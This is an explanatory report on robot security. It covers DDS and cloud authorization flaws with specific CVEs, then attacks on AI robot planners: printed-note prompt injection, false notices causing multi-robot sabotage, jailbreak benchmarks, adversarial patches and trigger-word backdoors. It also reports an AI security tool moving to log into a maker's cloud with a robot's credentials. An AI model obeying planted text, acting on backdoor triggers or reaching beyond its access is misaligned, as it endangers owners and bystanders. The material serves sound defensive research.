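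In its basic form, this process, called discovery, does not verify a new program's identity. A stranger's laptop on the same network can therefore read the robot's data and publish to a topic that the movement controller subscribes to, such as one for target speeds. The controller then receives commands from both the laptop and the robot's planner, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

Joining the building's Wi-Fi doesn't always let an attacker reach the robot's topics. DDS announcements normally stay within one local network, and some Wi-Fi routers block them. A maker can also send important topics only over cables inside the robot. DDS networks also use a domain number to keep neighbouring systems separate, but the number is not a password.

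Laflamme and Ruikai, founder of the security company Pwno, received a Go2 robot dog on 24 October 2025 and found a way to gain root access to it within two days. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) explains that the robot has a service for running programs that owners assemble in the phone app. In firmware 1.1.7, this service accepted program code from a DDS topic without checking the sender and ran it as root. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-27509. The pair also tied their code to a button on the robot's hand controller, so it stayed on the robot and ran again whenever someone pressed the button.

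Unitree asked the researchers to repeat the attack on version 1.1.11, where it failed because that version hid the relevant topics. But the service still ran whatever code it received, and later that day the researchers reached the same vulnerable code by altering ready-made programs stored in the phone app. This second route became CVE-2026-27510.

Unitree released version 1.1.13 with fixes in February 2026, but Laflamme expects the DDS flaw to remain on the education version because its buyers need open access for their own software. DDS has a security extension that can tell devices apart, so a laboratory could send commands to its own robot without letting every device on its network do the same.

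### What DDS Security adds

DDS Security lets programs verify each other's identity, limits what each may send and receive, and protects their messages. SROS2 is a set of tools that creates the necessary keys and files for robots running ROS 2. The process works as follows:

1. The maker or owner sets up a certificate authority, which holds a signing key that every program on the robot is configured to accept.
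2. Each program, or group of programs, gets its own private key and a certificate, a file signed by the authority that links the key to a name.
3. The authority signs a permissions file for each program, listing the topics it may publish and subscribe to. It also signs rules for the whole network, such as which topics need encryption and whether programs without certificates may join.
4. When two programs discover each other, they exchange certificates, and each signs a fresh random number to prove that it has the matching private key. They also agree on secret keys for their messages.
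5. The programs then encrypt their messages, or add a code that reveals any change. The receiver discards messages that fail the check.

With strict rules in place, the stranger's laptop may still see announcements, but it can't complete step 4. The permissions also limit what an attacker can do after taking over a program inside the robot. If the camera program is allowed to publish only images, an attacker who controls it can send false images but can't send speed commands.

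ROS 2 leaves these security features off unless a developer enables them. Even then, its permissive mode lets a program without security files start unprotected. Developers have to choose the "Enforce" setting to prevent this.

The computing power needed for encryption depends mainly on the amount of data and on whether the robot's processor has built-in encryption instructions. For example, a colour camera that sends 640 × 480 pixels 30 times a second produces about 28 megabytes a second before compression. A processor core that can encrypt 1 gigabyte a second, which is realistic with built-in instructions, would spend about 3% of its time encrypting this stream. A core that can encrypt only 50 megabytes a second would spend more than half its time on it. Every program that receives the images also has to decrypt them.

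Movement commands are much smaller. Protecting one adds a few dozen bytes and typically takes microseconds, while even a robot that sends motor commands 1,000 times a second has a millisecond for each. So the most dangerous messages are among the easiest to protect, and a maker whose robot has a slow processor could start with them.

Start-up takes longer too, because every pair of programs has to complete a handshake. If each of the 22 services that Mayoral-Vilches counted on the G1 had its own identity, there would be 231 pairs (22 × 21 ÷ 2). At a few milliseconds of calculation per pair, the handshakes would add about a second. Maintenance is probably the larger burden. Someone has to write the permissions, sign new ones when a developer adds a program, protect the authority's key and replace certificates before they expire. If a certificate expires unnoticed, part of the robot may not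 start.

DDS Security also has weaknesses. In version 1.1 of the standard, programs send their full list of permissions unencrypted during the handshake, which gives an eavesdropper a partial map of the robot's software (CVE-2019-15135). The software also has to read discovery messages before it can verify who sent them, so an unauthenticated attacker may be able to exploit a memory error in that code. An attacker with root access to one of the robot's computers can usually copy the private keys stored there, then pose as any program that runs on it.

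Another problem was the G1's gateway from WebRTC to DDS, which accepted messages without a login. If Unitree had enabled DDS Security without changing the gateway, an attacker could still have sent commands through it, because the gateway would have had a valid certificate. Each gateway has to check who is sending a message before passing it on.

### The Vision 60 and its control app

The Vision 60, a Ghost Robotics robot dog used by armed forces, had flaws both inside and outside DDS. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) covers version 0.27.2 of the robot's software, which ran ROS 2 without authentication by default. The robot's internal router also gave an address to any device plugged into the network ports on its body. A visitor could attach a small Wi-Fi access point, walk away and read the robot's data from a distance. DDS Security could have kept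 the visitor from reading the messages, but the router should also have rejected unknown devices.

It would not have protected the link from the operator's tablet, which used a separate protocol based on MAVLink, a common standard for drones. This link had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could record genuine commands and resend them from another computer. The current version of MAVLink supports message signing, but like the security features in DDS, it is optional.

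Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) described three more flaws, in version 5.5.0 of the control app:

| Flaw | What was missing | What an attacker on the robot's network could do | Standard remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | A login for the administration page and control interface | Watch the cameras, steer the robot and use its stop commands | A personal login for each operator, with limits on what each may do |
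| CVE-2026-12990 | Checks on who joins a session | Join a session with a modified app, unnoticed by the operator | One controlling session at a time, with a visible handover |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Proof that messages are genuine and unaltered | Disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | An encrypted connection on which the app and robot verify each other |

INCIBE lists the app as the affected product, but a new app alone would not fix the flaws, because an attacker can modify the app or write another program that sends the same commands. The robot itself has to carry out the checks. CVE-2026-12991 is especially serious because it takes away the operator's usual way of stopping the robot. INCIBE reported no fix for any of the six flaws when it published them.

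### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases, the software treated anyone who could connect as authorized. Unitree's robots accepted anyone who had a common key, its cloud accepted anyone with an account, and the Vision 60 accepted anyone on its network. This may be reasonable in a laboratory, where everyone within reach works on the robot, but not when the robot is in a lobby or rented out. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer quoted by Qiao, says Unitree's robot dogs often shipped with remote login and low-level control enabled for developers, functions that carmakers usually turn off before sale.

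Another common error was to run outside data as a command with root access. The data was Wi-Fi settings in UniPwn, an uploaded file on the G1 and an owner's program on the Go2. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a new flaw of this type, a command injection in older Go2 firmware with a severity of 9.4.

Keys stored in software have also created security flaws more than once. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes how outsiders could obtain the key material that protects Unitree's firmware files and alter an update. In February 2026 the flaw appeared to affect all the company's products, although nobody had publicly shown how to get an altered update onto a robot.

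None of these errors required advanced AI to exploit, and most have standard fixes in other networked products. Unitree appears so often partly because its robots are affordable and easy for researchers to buy, Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum. The problem isn't limited to Unitree or to cheap robots, since the Vision 60 is also vulnerable. The entries for the G1's Bluetooth flaw, the Vision 60 and the latest Go2 flaw record no known attacks by criminals, but an attack might leave no trace on a robot that keeps no security logs.

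How quickly owners get protection depends a lot on where the error is:

| Location of the error | Example | Time to repair | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's server | UniBLEed's missing ownership check | About two months from the report | Nothing |
| The robot's software | The Go2's flaw involving stored programs | About four months from discovery | Install an update |
| The radio hardware | The G1's unencrypted remote control | Not until the next hardware generation | Replace the robot, or the affected parts if Unitree offers them |

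## What happens when a whole fleet depends on one cloud service?

A home router normally blocks connections from outside, so an owner's phone on a mobile network can't connect directly to a robot at home. Most makers get around this by having each robot open a connection to their cloud when it starts, and keep it open. The robot receives the owner's commands over this connection and uploads video, maps and telemetry. The same cloud usually manages accounts, sends out updates and lets the maker's staff log in to a robot that needs help.

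Many robots communicate with their cloud service using MQTT, a messaging standard for connected devices. Like DDS, MQTT sorts messages into topics, but every message passes through a central server called a broker, which can check its sender and destination. This makes the traffic easier to control than messages on a robot's internal network, but a mistake in the broker's rules applies to every robot connected to it.

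The UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots works only over Bluetooth, so the attacker or an already infected robot has to be near each target. An attacker can exploit a cloud flaw from anywhere, and at ten requests a second, a program could work through 7,000 robots in about 12 minutes.

### A valid user and someone else's robot

Suppose Ana owns robot A and Ben owns robot B. When Ana logs in, the server gives her app a token, a string of characters that proves who she is. The app sends the token with every request. Before sending video from a robot, the server should check that the token is valid and that the account owns that robot.

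| Request | Valid token? | Owns the robot? | Server that checks both | Server that checks only the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for video from A | Yes | Yes | Sends it | Sends it |
| Ana asks for video from B | Yes | No | Refuses | Sends it |
| Someone without an account asks for video from B | No | No | Refuses | Refuses |

The second server authenticates Ana correctly but never checks what she is authorised to do. Ordinary testing can easily miss this, because Ana's app requests only her own robot and the server rejects anyone without an account. The error appears only when someone changes the robot's number in a request.

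To fix it, the maker has the server check a list of owners on every request, for commands as well as video, to confirm that the account owns the robot. The list has to change when Ana sells her robot. The robots need limits too, because each one also logs in to the cloud. Robot A's credentials should only let it report its own state and receive its own commands.

Encryption doesn't solve the problem. Ana's connection to the server may be perfectly encrypted, in which case Ben's video reaches her securely.

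### One login for thousands of vacuums

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, came across this kind of error in early 2026 while trying to steer a new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. An AI coding assistant helped Azdoufal work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the credentials for that one vacuum also gave access to live video, sound, maps and status data from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries.

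DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* attributes the problem to a "backend validation issue" that also affected some of its power stations, which may be why some reports counted more than 10,000 devices. The company says its staff found the flaw in late January, before two researchers reported it. DJI released patches on 8 and 10 February, and owners didn't have to do anything.

Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* reports that a DJI spokesperson told The Verge the flaw was fixed, but about half an hour later Azdoufal showed thousands of robots still reporting in, including the journalist's own. Azdoufal also said that other flaws remained, including a way around the PIN that protects the camera. DJI says the Romo already holds three security certifications. If it held them before February, the certification tests missed the flaw.

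At SharkNinja, the vacuums themselves had excessive permissions. A researcher known as tokay0 took one apart and extracted its certificate, the file that identifies it to the cloud. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the cloud to a set of private inboxes, one for each vacuum. SharkNinja's rules let anyone with one vacuum's certificate put commands in the other vacuums' inboxes, and software on those vacuums ran the commands as root. An attacker would therefore have needed physical access to only one vacuum, which could be their own.

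Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 tried the attack only on vacuums bought for the purpose, and watched live video from one of them. To estimate the scale, tokay0 monitored one Amazon cloud region, a geographic group of data centres, for 24 hours and saw 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of those devices, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply linked to the command feature, so they probably had it, but nobody showed that each one could be taken over. Each certificate worked only in its own region, which limited how many vacuums one stolen certificate could reach.

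SharkNinja fixed the permissions in its cloud on 20 July 2026. Unless it has also changed the software on the vacuums, someone who gains control of the company's cloud could probably still run commands on them.

### What the robots had heard

Energize Lab sells Eiliko, a small talking robot, as a companion. The robot's cloud held much more intimate data than floor plans. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, in which Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

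The service had also analysed the conversations to build profiles of its users, with names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits. One profile described a 52-year-old woman as isolated and distrustful of her family, information that would be useful to a fraudster. Azdoufal could search the whole database, and a search for "suicide" brought up passages from people asking about death.

To test Azdoufal's access, a reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. When the reporter asked whether the toy shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

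Azdoufal could also change what the robot said by altering its memory and the instructions to its language model. After these changes, the robot told the reporter that her parents had died in a car accident and that the Earth was flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some of the model's safeguards still worked, such as warning against getting into a stranger's car, but they didn't protect the memory and instructions that the cloud supplied. Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. When TechSpot reported this in October 2026, Energize Lab was not answering questions about it.

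### The tunnel in Unitree's Go1

Unitree's Go1 robot dog had a different weakness, a program that started with the robot and opened a tunnel through CloudSail, another company's remote-access service. Anyone with the right management key could use the tunnel to reach a dog behind its owner's firewall. AHA!, a hacker group that can assign CVE numbers, reported in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that Unitree had not documented the tunnel or asked owners to agree to it.

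Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later published UniPwn, recovered a working key to the service. They found 1,919 Go1 robot dogs that had connected to it, according to CyberInsider. Most had Chinese internet addresses, but some were at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Waterloo. The key gave access to the dogs' cameras without a login, and to the local networks the dogs were on. If an owner had kept the default password, an attacker could take full control of the dog.

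AHA! rated the flaw only 6.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker first needs the key. Severity scores like this one also don't reflect how many machines one key gives access to, so they can understate the danger of a flaw that affects a whole fleet.

Makris and Finisterre called the tunnel a backdoor, but Makris told Axios that they couldn't say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or had just designed the system badly (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). US congressman John Moolenaar called the backdoor intentional. Unitree called it a vulnerability, said that hackers had illegally obtained the key, and shut the service down. The company also said that such services are common on robots, which may be true, but owners can't decide whether to close a tunnel they don't know about.

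### Which cases involved real attackers?

In the clearest case, strangers took over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American homes in May 2024. Australia's ABC News reported that they shouted racist abuse through the speaker of one in Minnesota and used another in Los Angeles to chase a dog. Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from other websites. That would explain how they got into the accounts, but not how they got past the PIN protecting the camera. Researchers had shown in December 2023 that only the phone app checked the PIN, so someone with a modified app could skip it.

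Credential stuffing works on one account at a time, and only if the owner has reused a password. So the weakness that attackers are known to have used exposed far fewer homes than the flaws researchers found at DJI and SharkNinja.

There is no public evidence of criminal use in the DJI and Eiliko cases. DJI says the activity it saw was "primarily" researchers' testing and that it found no evidence of misused data. The Verge's investigation of Eiliko involved only a researcher and a consenting reporter. The Go1 case is less clear, because Unitree accuses hackers of using the key to modify data on customers' machines, in a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. Unitree may mean Makris and Finisterre, who say they tested the access on each other's robot dogs, or somebody else.

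The lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance. When a server doesn't check who owns a robot, an intruder's request looks much like an owner's. Only the maker could tell them apart, using its logs if it kept any, and it has little reason to publicise what it finds.

### What the G1 sends home

A cloud connection can also put owners at risk from the maker. The dispute over Unitree's G1 humanoid is about what data the robot sends when it hasn't been hacked.

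Alias Robotics examined the G1's programs and recorded its network connections in September 2025. The robot connected to two telemetry servers within five seconds of starting, and reconnected within seconds if the link dropped. The traffic was encrypted, so the researchers recorded the data as the robot's software passed it to the encryption function. Over ten minutes on 9 September, they found a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds.

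*Cybersecurity AI*, the shorter of the two resulting papers, lists what these reports contained. Its claims about sound and video rest on other evidence.

| Data | Evidence | In the captured reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, orientation, joint torque and temperature | The reports themselves | Yes |
| Active services, processor and memory use | The reports themselves | Yes |
| Sound | The microphones published continuously inside the robot, and the chat program had a connection to an outside server | No |
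| Video | The camera was publishing, and the robot had software for streaming video to Amazon's cloud | No |
| Laser scans and position | The sensors published these inside the robot | No |

*Cybersecurity AI* acknowledges that its "limited telemetry inspection" could not confirm the surveillance it describes. Other passages are worded less carefully, and the abstract of the longer paper by Mayoral-Vilches lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmitted. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* went further, reporting that captured samples showed the robot sending sound and video, but the published list of captured data doesn't support that.

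The paper's figure of about 1.03 megabits a second for the main telemetry connection remains unexplained. At that rate, the connection would carry 77 megabytes in ten minutes, but two or three of the reports add up to less than 15 kilobytes. Compressed video could account for the difference, or the figure may be a short peak or an estimate of how much the connection could carry.

When a person talks to the robot, some sound, or text made from it, probably leaves the robot, because the chat program uses an outside server. It is unclear whether the G1 also sends sound or video when nobody is using those functions. A longer recording of its network traffic could answer this, especially if researchers compared the traffic in a quiet, dark room with the traffic during a conversation. Many owners could do this, since universities, research institutions and individual developers bought 74% of the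 humanoids Unitree sold in 2025, according to a Tech Times report cited in Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*.

Unitree denies that the robot's operating data involves privacy. In a statement on 29 September 2025, quoted by IEEE Spectrum, the company acknowledged "security vulnerabilities and network-related issues" and said it had completed most of the fixes. Neither response settles whether the G1 had sent sound or video.

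The researchers also found weak encryption on the robot's configuration files, which describe its services and network settings. The outer layer of encryption used the same key on every G1, the same kind of error that UniPwn exploited in Bluetooth set-up. The inner layer disguised the data with a predictable sequence of numbers that had only about 4.3 billion possible starting points, few enough for a computer to try them all. The researchers broke the outer layer completely but hadn't finished working out the inner one.

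Even so, they called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no secrets stored in its software, which contradicts their finding about the shared key. The paper also recommends defences based on Cybersecurity AI, a tool that Alias Robotics develops, so the company had a commercial interest in the result.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran that tool on the G1 to see whether a hacked robot could attack its maker's cloud. Unitree's broker rejected anonymous logins. The tool then prepared to log in with the robot's own credentials, but the researchers stopped there for ethical reasons. So the test doesn't show whether Unitree's cloud would have stopped that robot from reaching the others, which SharkNinja's cloud failed to do.

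### People who can see and move the robot

To help a household robot with the laundry, a remote operator has to see the room and move the robot's arms. Someone who steals the operator's password or takes over the operator's computer may get the same view and control without finding any flaw in the robot. One operator may also serve many homes. A dishonest employee could misuse the access they already have.

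The best-documented example so far is Yarbo, which sells yard robots that mow lawns and clear snow. The company built in a remote login so its engineers could diagnose faults and install upgrades. In May 2026 Makris showed that every robot had the same root password. Information Age puts the number of reachable robots at more than 11,000.

Owners could do little about it. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* notes that no setting turned the service off and that it survived a factory reset. If an owner changed the password, the next firmware update changed it back. According to TechSpot, Makris could restart a machine while its owner was using the emergency shutdown.

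Yarbo's co-founder, Kenneth Kohlmann, confirmed the main findings. He said the robot restored deleted files to guard against accidental damage, and conceded that this could also make remote access hard to remove. The company disabled the tunnels temporarily and reset the passwords. It promised to limit access to authorised staff, require the owner's permission, and log who connected, when and why.

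Makers of household humanoids could adopt the same rules, but if only the cloud checks for permission, an intruder who controls the cloud can approve their own access. In a safer design, the owner's phone would sign a permission for one operator and a limited time, and the robot would verify the signature before turning on its cameras for the session. A light that the operator can't switch off would also show people in the room that someone is watching. These measures wouldn't stop an approved operator from looking around, so the maker would still need to supervise its staff and limit what they can record.

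Yarbo also plans to give each robot its own password, derived from the robot's identity. Individual passwords protect a fleet only if attackers can't calculate them. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes vacuums whose individual Wi-Fi keys anyone could easily work out from the serial numbers.

### The same connection carries the repairs

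When a maker fixes a rule in its cloud, the fix can protect every robot within minutes, even if their owners never install updates. Unitree blocked the known Go1 key the day after Makris and Finisterre emailed the company, and it later fixed UniBLEed's missing ownership check, also on its own servers.

Makers can take months to make such a correction. The two researchers first raised their suspicions about the Go1 in December 2023, more than 15 months before Unitree blocked the key. SharkNinja received tokay0's report on 1 March 2026 and took 141 days to fix the flaw, although the repair required no new firmware, according to Tom's Hardware. The fix came a week after tokay0 published the method.

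Taking a robot offline protects it from attacks through the cloud, but also prevents it from receiving security fixes. Yarbo told owners they could keep their machines offline without losing the warranty, then asked them to reconnect briefly for the security update. Blocking a robot's outgoing traffic involves the same tradeoff.

The update channel is also a valuable target. CISA warns that the flaws in Ecovacs's vacuums could have let an attacker send them malicious updates. A maker can reduce this risk by signing updates with a key kept off its cloud servers and having each robot reject any update without a valid signature. An intruder in the cloud could then withhold an update but couldn't forge one. Releasing updates to a few robots first limits the damage from a bad update, but the other robots wait a little longer for security fixes.

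## How can a robot's learned controller be made to misbehave?

The attacks on Bluetooth set-up, internal networks and cloud services mostly depended on errors that a programmer could correct. A learned controller can fail even when the software around it has no such error. It turns what the cameras and microphones pick up into actions, so anyone who can put a sign in front of a camera may be able to change what the robot does.

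Ordinary programs can keep instructions and data separate. For example, passing the Wi-Fi name separately from the command would have stopped UniPwn's command injection. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. The maker's rules, the user's request and the words on a sign all become one sequence of numbers, and the model computes its output from the whole sequence. Training can make a model much more likely to follow the user than the sign, but unusual wording may still make it follow the sign.

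Ignoring every sign would also be unsafe. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that robots and self-driving cars need to obey some of the text they see, such as a "Road Closed" sign. Genuine and malicious signs both reach the model as pixels, which don't show who put the signs there.

Once an attack is known, the maker can retrain the model, which may stop that particular attack. But the new model still has to act on what it sees, and its behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained parameters, which nobody can check for errors the way a programmer checks code.

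### Printed notes beside a sorting arm

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested how often a printed note could redirect a robot's planner. They photographed a table with a robot arm, three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a paper note just below the baskets. They gave each photograph and a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket, to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model then output an item, a basket and the steps for the arm.

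The team tried each of 20 malicious notes with three table layouts and three versions of the command, ten times per combination, for a total of 1,800 trials on each of three models. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer matched what the note asked for. The arm didn't move, so the trials tested only the planner's decisions, not the movements that would follow.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Followed it when mentioned | Attack success | With a warning | With a second check | With text covered |
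|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each model also had to explain its decision, and in 99.9% of the successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. The models had therefore read the text correctly but wrongly treated it as authoritative. A harmless note wishing the reader a nice day never changed the outcome.

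Notes worded as plain labels, such as one marking a collection point, never worked, while notes written to look like orders from the system, an operator or a safety authority worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. An attacker with access to the same model could test many notes beforehand and print only the best one, so the averages in the table probably understate what a well-prepared attacker could do. However, all three models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better.

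More detailed commands did not protect against the attacks. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41.2% of the time when the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when it only named the basket. Notes that rewrote the rule worked only if the command had stated one. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that an explicit rule gives a malicious sign something to overwrite.

The researchers also tested three defences. The simplest was a warning in the model's instructions to ignore any text in the scene. It nearly eliminated the attacks on Gemini, but GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the command included the sorting rule. Another defence asked the same model, in a separate call, whether the plan matched the original command. This roughly doubles the number of model calls, and some notes about safety still worked.

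Covering all text in the image before the model processed it stopped every attack, but it would also prevent a robot from reading a medicine label or a shelf number. The method depends on software finding all the text, which may be harder with handwriting. It also doesn't protect against speech, which can reach a planner as text, so a robot that takes orders from any voice is open to the same kind of attack.

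### Separating what a robot reads from what it obeys

Chang and colleagues tried to keep useful signs while blocking malicious ones. Their defence splits the work into three model calls:

1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image, without acting on them.
2. The second compares the list with the user's request and decides whether it contains a genuine warning or an attempt to redirect the task.
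3. The third plans the action, following either the warning or the user's request.

In tests on image editing and robot manipulation with seven models, the defence cut the average success rate of misleading text to 2.46%. Most of the models still followed more than 95% of the helpful signs. In an image-editing test, a simpler filter that removed every instruction it found in an image blocked all the misleading text, but it also blocked all the helpful text.

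The team also demonstrated the defence on a small robot arm. A user asked the arm to put a toy in a box, next to a handwritten warning that the paint was wet. Without the defence, the planner ignored the warning, and in another scene it refused a harmless request because of words in a nearby artwork. The defence handled both cases correctly, but two scenes are too few to establish a success rate.

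Three calls take longer than one, and Chang and colleagues warn that the delay could matter in driving. The defence was also much less effective with one of the smaller models, DeepSeek-VL, which followed only 38% of helpful signs in one comparison.

False warnings are a harder problem. When the second call accepts a warning as genuine, the planner sets aside the user's request, so a convincing fake could still stop the robot. In a simulated kitchen in *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), a robot assigned to put food in the fridge delivered nothing in any of ten runs after a false message that the fridge was leaking. A maker could let signs stop or slow a robot but never give it a new task. Attackers could still disrupt the robot's work, but directing it would be much harder.

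### When several robots share one planner

The same simulated kitchen also had teams of two or three robots. One language model chose the whole team's actions in a single call, using a prompt that contained every robot's observations. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted a false contamination notice into one robot's observations, with instructions for it to break a mug and an egg.

When the first robot in the prompt received the notice, the second robot carried out at least part of the sabotage in all five runs, although its own observations were clean. When the second robot received the notice, the first never joined in. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, arguing that the model has already chosen the first robot's action before it reaches the notice. That explanation doesn't fit a single call, because the model processes the whole prompt before it writes any action.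 The model may have tended to give extra jobs to robots later in the list, which would also explain why the second robot did most of the breaking when both received the notice.

In 13 of the 30 attacks on teams, the robots completed both their real job and the sabotage. An operator who only checked whether the food had reached the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong.

Giving each robot its own model call stopped the sabotage from spreading to the second robot. In a repeat of the experiment, the second robot joined in three of five runs with a shared call and in none with separate calls. But the robot that received the notice still followed it. The defence also needs more model calls, and the robots coordinate less closely when each call contains only one robot's observations.

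The team then tried 12 reworded notices against the separate calls. Eleven failed to make the second robot break anything. The other, which reached the robot through shared memory, presented the sabotage as a way to protect the food the robot was handling. It worked in one of five runs, after the robot had finished its real task. These percentages are rough because most conditions had only five runs. They may also be too high for real robots, because the team inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it.

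### Harmful requests and RoboJailBench

Sometimes the attacker is the person giving the commands. In 2024, two attacks, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, showed that jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's refusals, also worked on robots controlled by language models.

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for such attacks and the defences against them. It has 590 images from robots, self-driving cars and an image generator. Each comes with a harmful request and a harmless one that the machine could carry out in that scene, such as smashing a water bottle or putting it away in a drawer. The model has to accept or refuse each request. A good defence should make it refuse the harmful ones and still accept the harmless ones.

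The team tested four attacks and two defences on Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an earlier version of Google's robot planner. One defence added safety instructions to the prompt. The other was RoboGuard, a separate guard that uses safety rules and a description of the robot's surroundings. The table averages the results over the benchmark's six image sets, counting each set equally.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests accepted |
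|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 94% |
| Safety instructions | 66% | 98% |
| RoboGuard | 65% | 100% |

Neither defence made the model less useful, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded. The strongest attack, which rewords a harmful action so that it sounds harmless, worked 93% to 100% of the time on four of the six image sets with either defence in place. RoboGuard made no difference to this attack on any set, but it cut the success rate of another attack, RoboPAIR, from 81% to 31% on the images made for the benchmark.

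Yeke and colleagues found that RoboGuard fails partly because it translates a request into the commands the robot's software offers, and words such as "boiling" or "violently" can disappear in the translation. RoboGuard may then approve a plan that looks like an ordinary handover or movement. Unlike the safety instructions, RoboGuard also needs someone to write the rules and describe the surroundings.

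A usefulness score of 100% doesn't mean that a robot could complete every task with the guard running, because the model saw a single image and answered only "okay" or "deny".

### Patterns computed to mislead a controller

An adversarial patch needs no words. In plain notation, the attacker looks for the patch p* that gives the largest average error in the controller's actions:

p* = arg max E[ d( f(x ⊕ p, u), f(x, u) ) ], over all printable patches p

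f is the controller, u is the user's request, x is a camera view, and x ⊕ p is the same view with the patch in it. The function d measures how much the patch changes the controller's action. E averages this difference over many camera views, because the patch has to keep working as the arm moves and the light changes. A program finds an effective patch by starting with some pattern, calculating how each pixel affects the average difference, adjusting the pixels a little, and repeating.

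Earlier attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models assumed that the attacker could use camera images from the entire task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses only the opening frames, although the attacker still needs some access to the model's internal calculations. The attack replaces d with two quantities that are easier to compute: how far the patch shifts the model's attention away from the objects named in the request, and how strongly it pushes the arm towards abrupt turns. Computing a patch took about 50 seconds on one data-centre chip.

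In simulation, the open model OpenVLA failed 81% of its tasks when the patch came from the first 30 frames, and 59% when it came from the first 10. The team then printed an 18 cm square patch and placed it in front of a real arm running OpenVLA, with 50 trials for each condition:

| Task on the real arm | Success without the patch | Success with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a pot | 72% | 12% |
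| Moving a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

The simulated and real figures measure slightly different things. The 81% from simulation includes tasks the robot would have failed anyway, while the real tests also measured how often the arm failed without a patch. Relative to that baseline, the patch reduced the arm's successes by 83% on one task and 86% on the other. The attack therefore seems to work with a real camera as well as in simulation.

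The conditions favoured the attacker, though, because the camera was fixed above the table and a rigid support kept the patch facing it. A walking humanoid would see the patch from changing distances and angles. Wang and colleagues also report no trials with an ordinary picture of the same size, so some of the drop may have come from the unfamiliar object itself. The patch only made the arm fail, and getting it to perform a particular harmful action would be harder.

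Simple image processing gave almost no protection against the patch. JPEG compression reduced the failure rate in simulation from 81% to 79%, and blurring reduced it to 80%. Chang and colleagues found that compression worked far better against faint noise spread over a whole image, cutting the attack's success rate from 94% to less than 4%. Faint noise depends on fine detail that compression discards, whereas a patch can use larger shapes and stronger contrasts.

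Keeping the model's parameters secret may help more. Chang and colleagues computed noise for one open model and found that it redirected a second open model in at most 14% of cases and GPT-4o in about 1%. A printed patch might transfer better or worse. Secrecy also gives less protection to a robot maker that builds on a published model.

### Backdoors in training data and downloaded models

An attacker can also plant the misbehaviour before the robot reaches its owner. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on robots that send their requests to a large language model on a central server. The work, from Binghamton University, will appear in the proceedings of IROS 2026, a major robotics conference.

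Many robot makers don't retrain the large model. They train a small set of extra parameters for a particular job, such as kitchen work, and the robot sends these with each request. In MuTRAP, the attacker supplies the training data for these parameters or does the training, but can't touch the central model or the robot. The training reduces the sum of two errors:

total error = error on normal requests + error on requests with a trigger

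The training examples pair normal requests with normal plans, and requests that contain a trigger word with harmful plans. The finished planner produces a plan for making coffee when someone asks for coffee, but produces the harmful plan when the request contains the trigger word.

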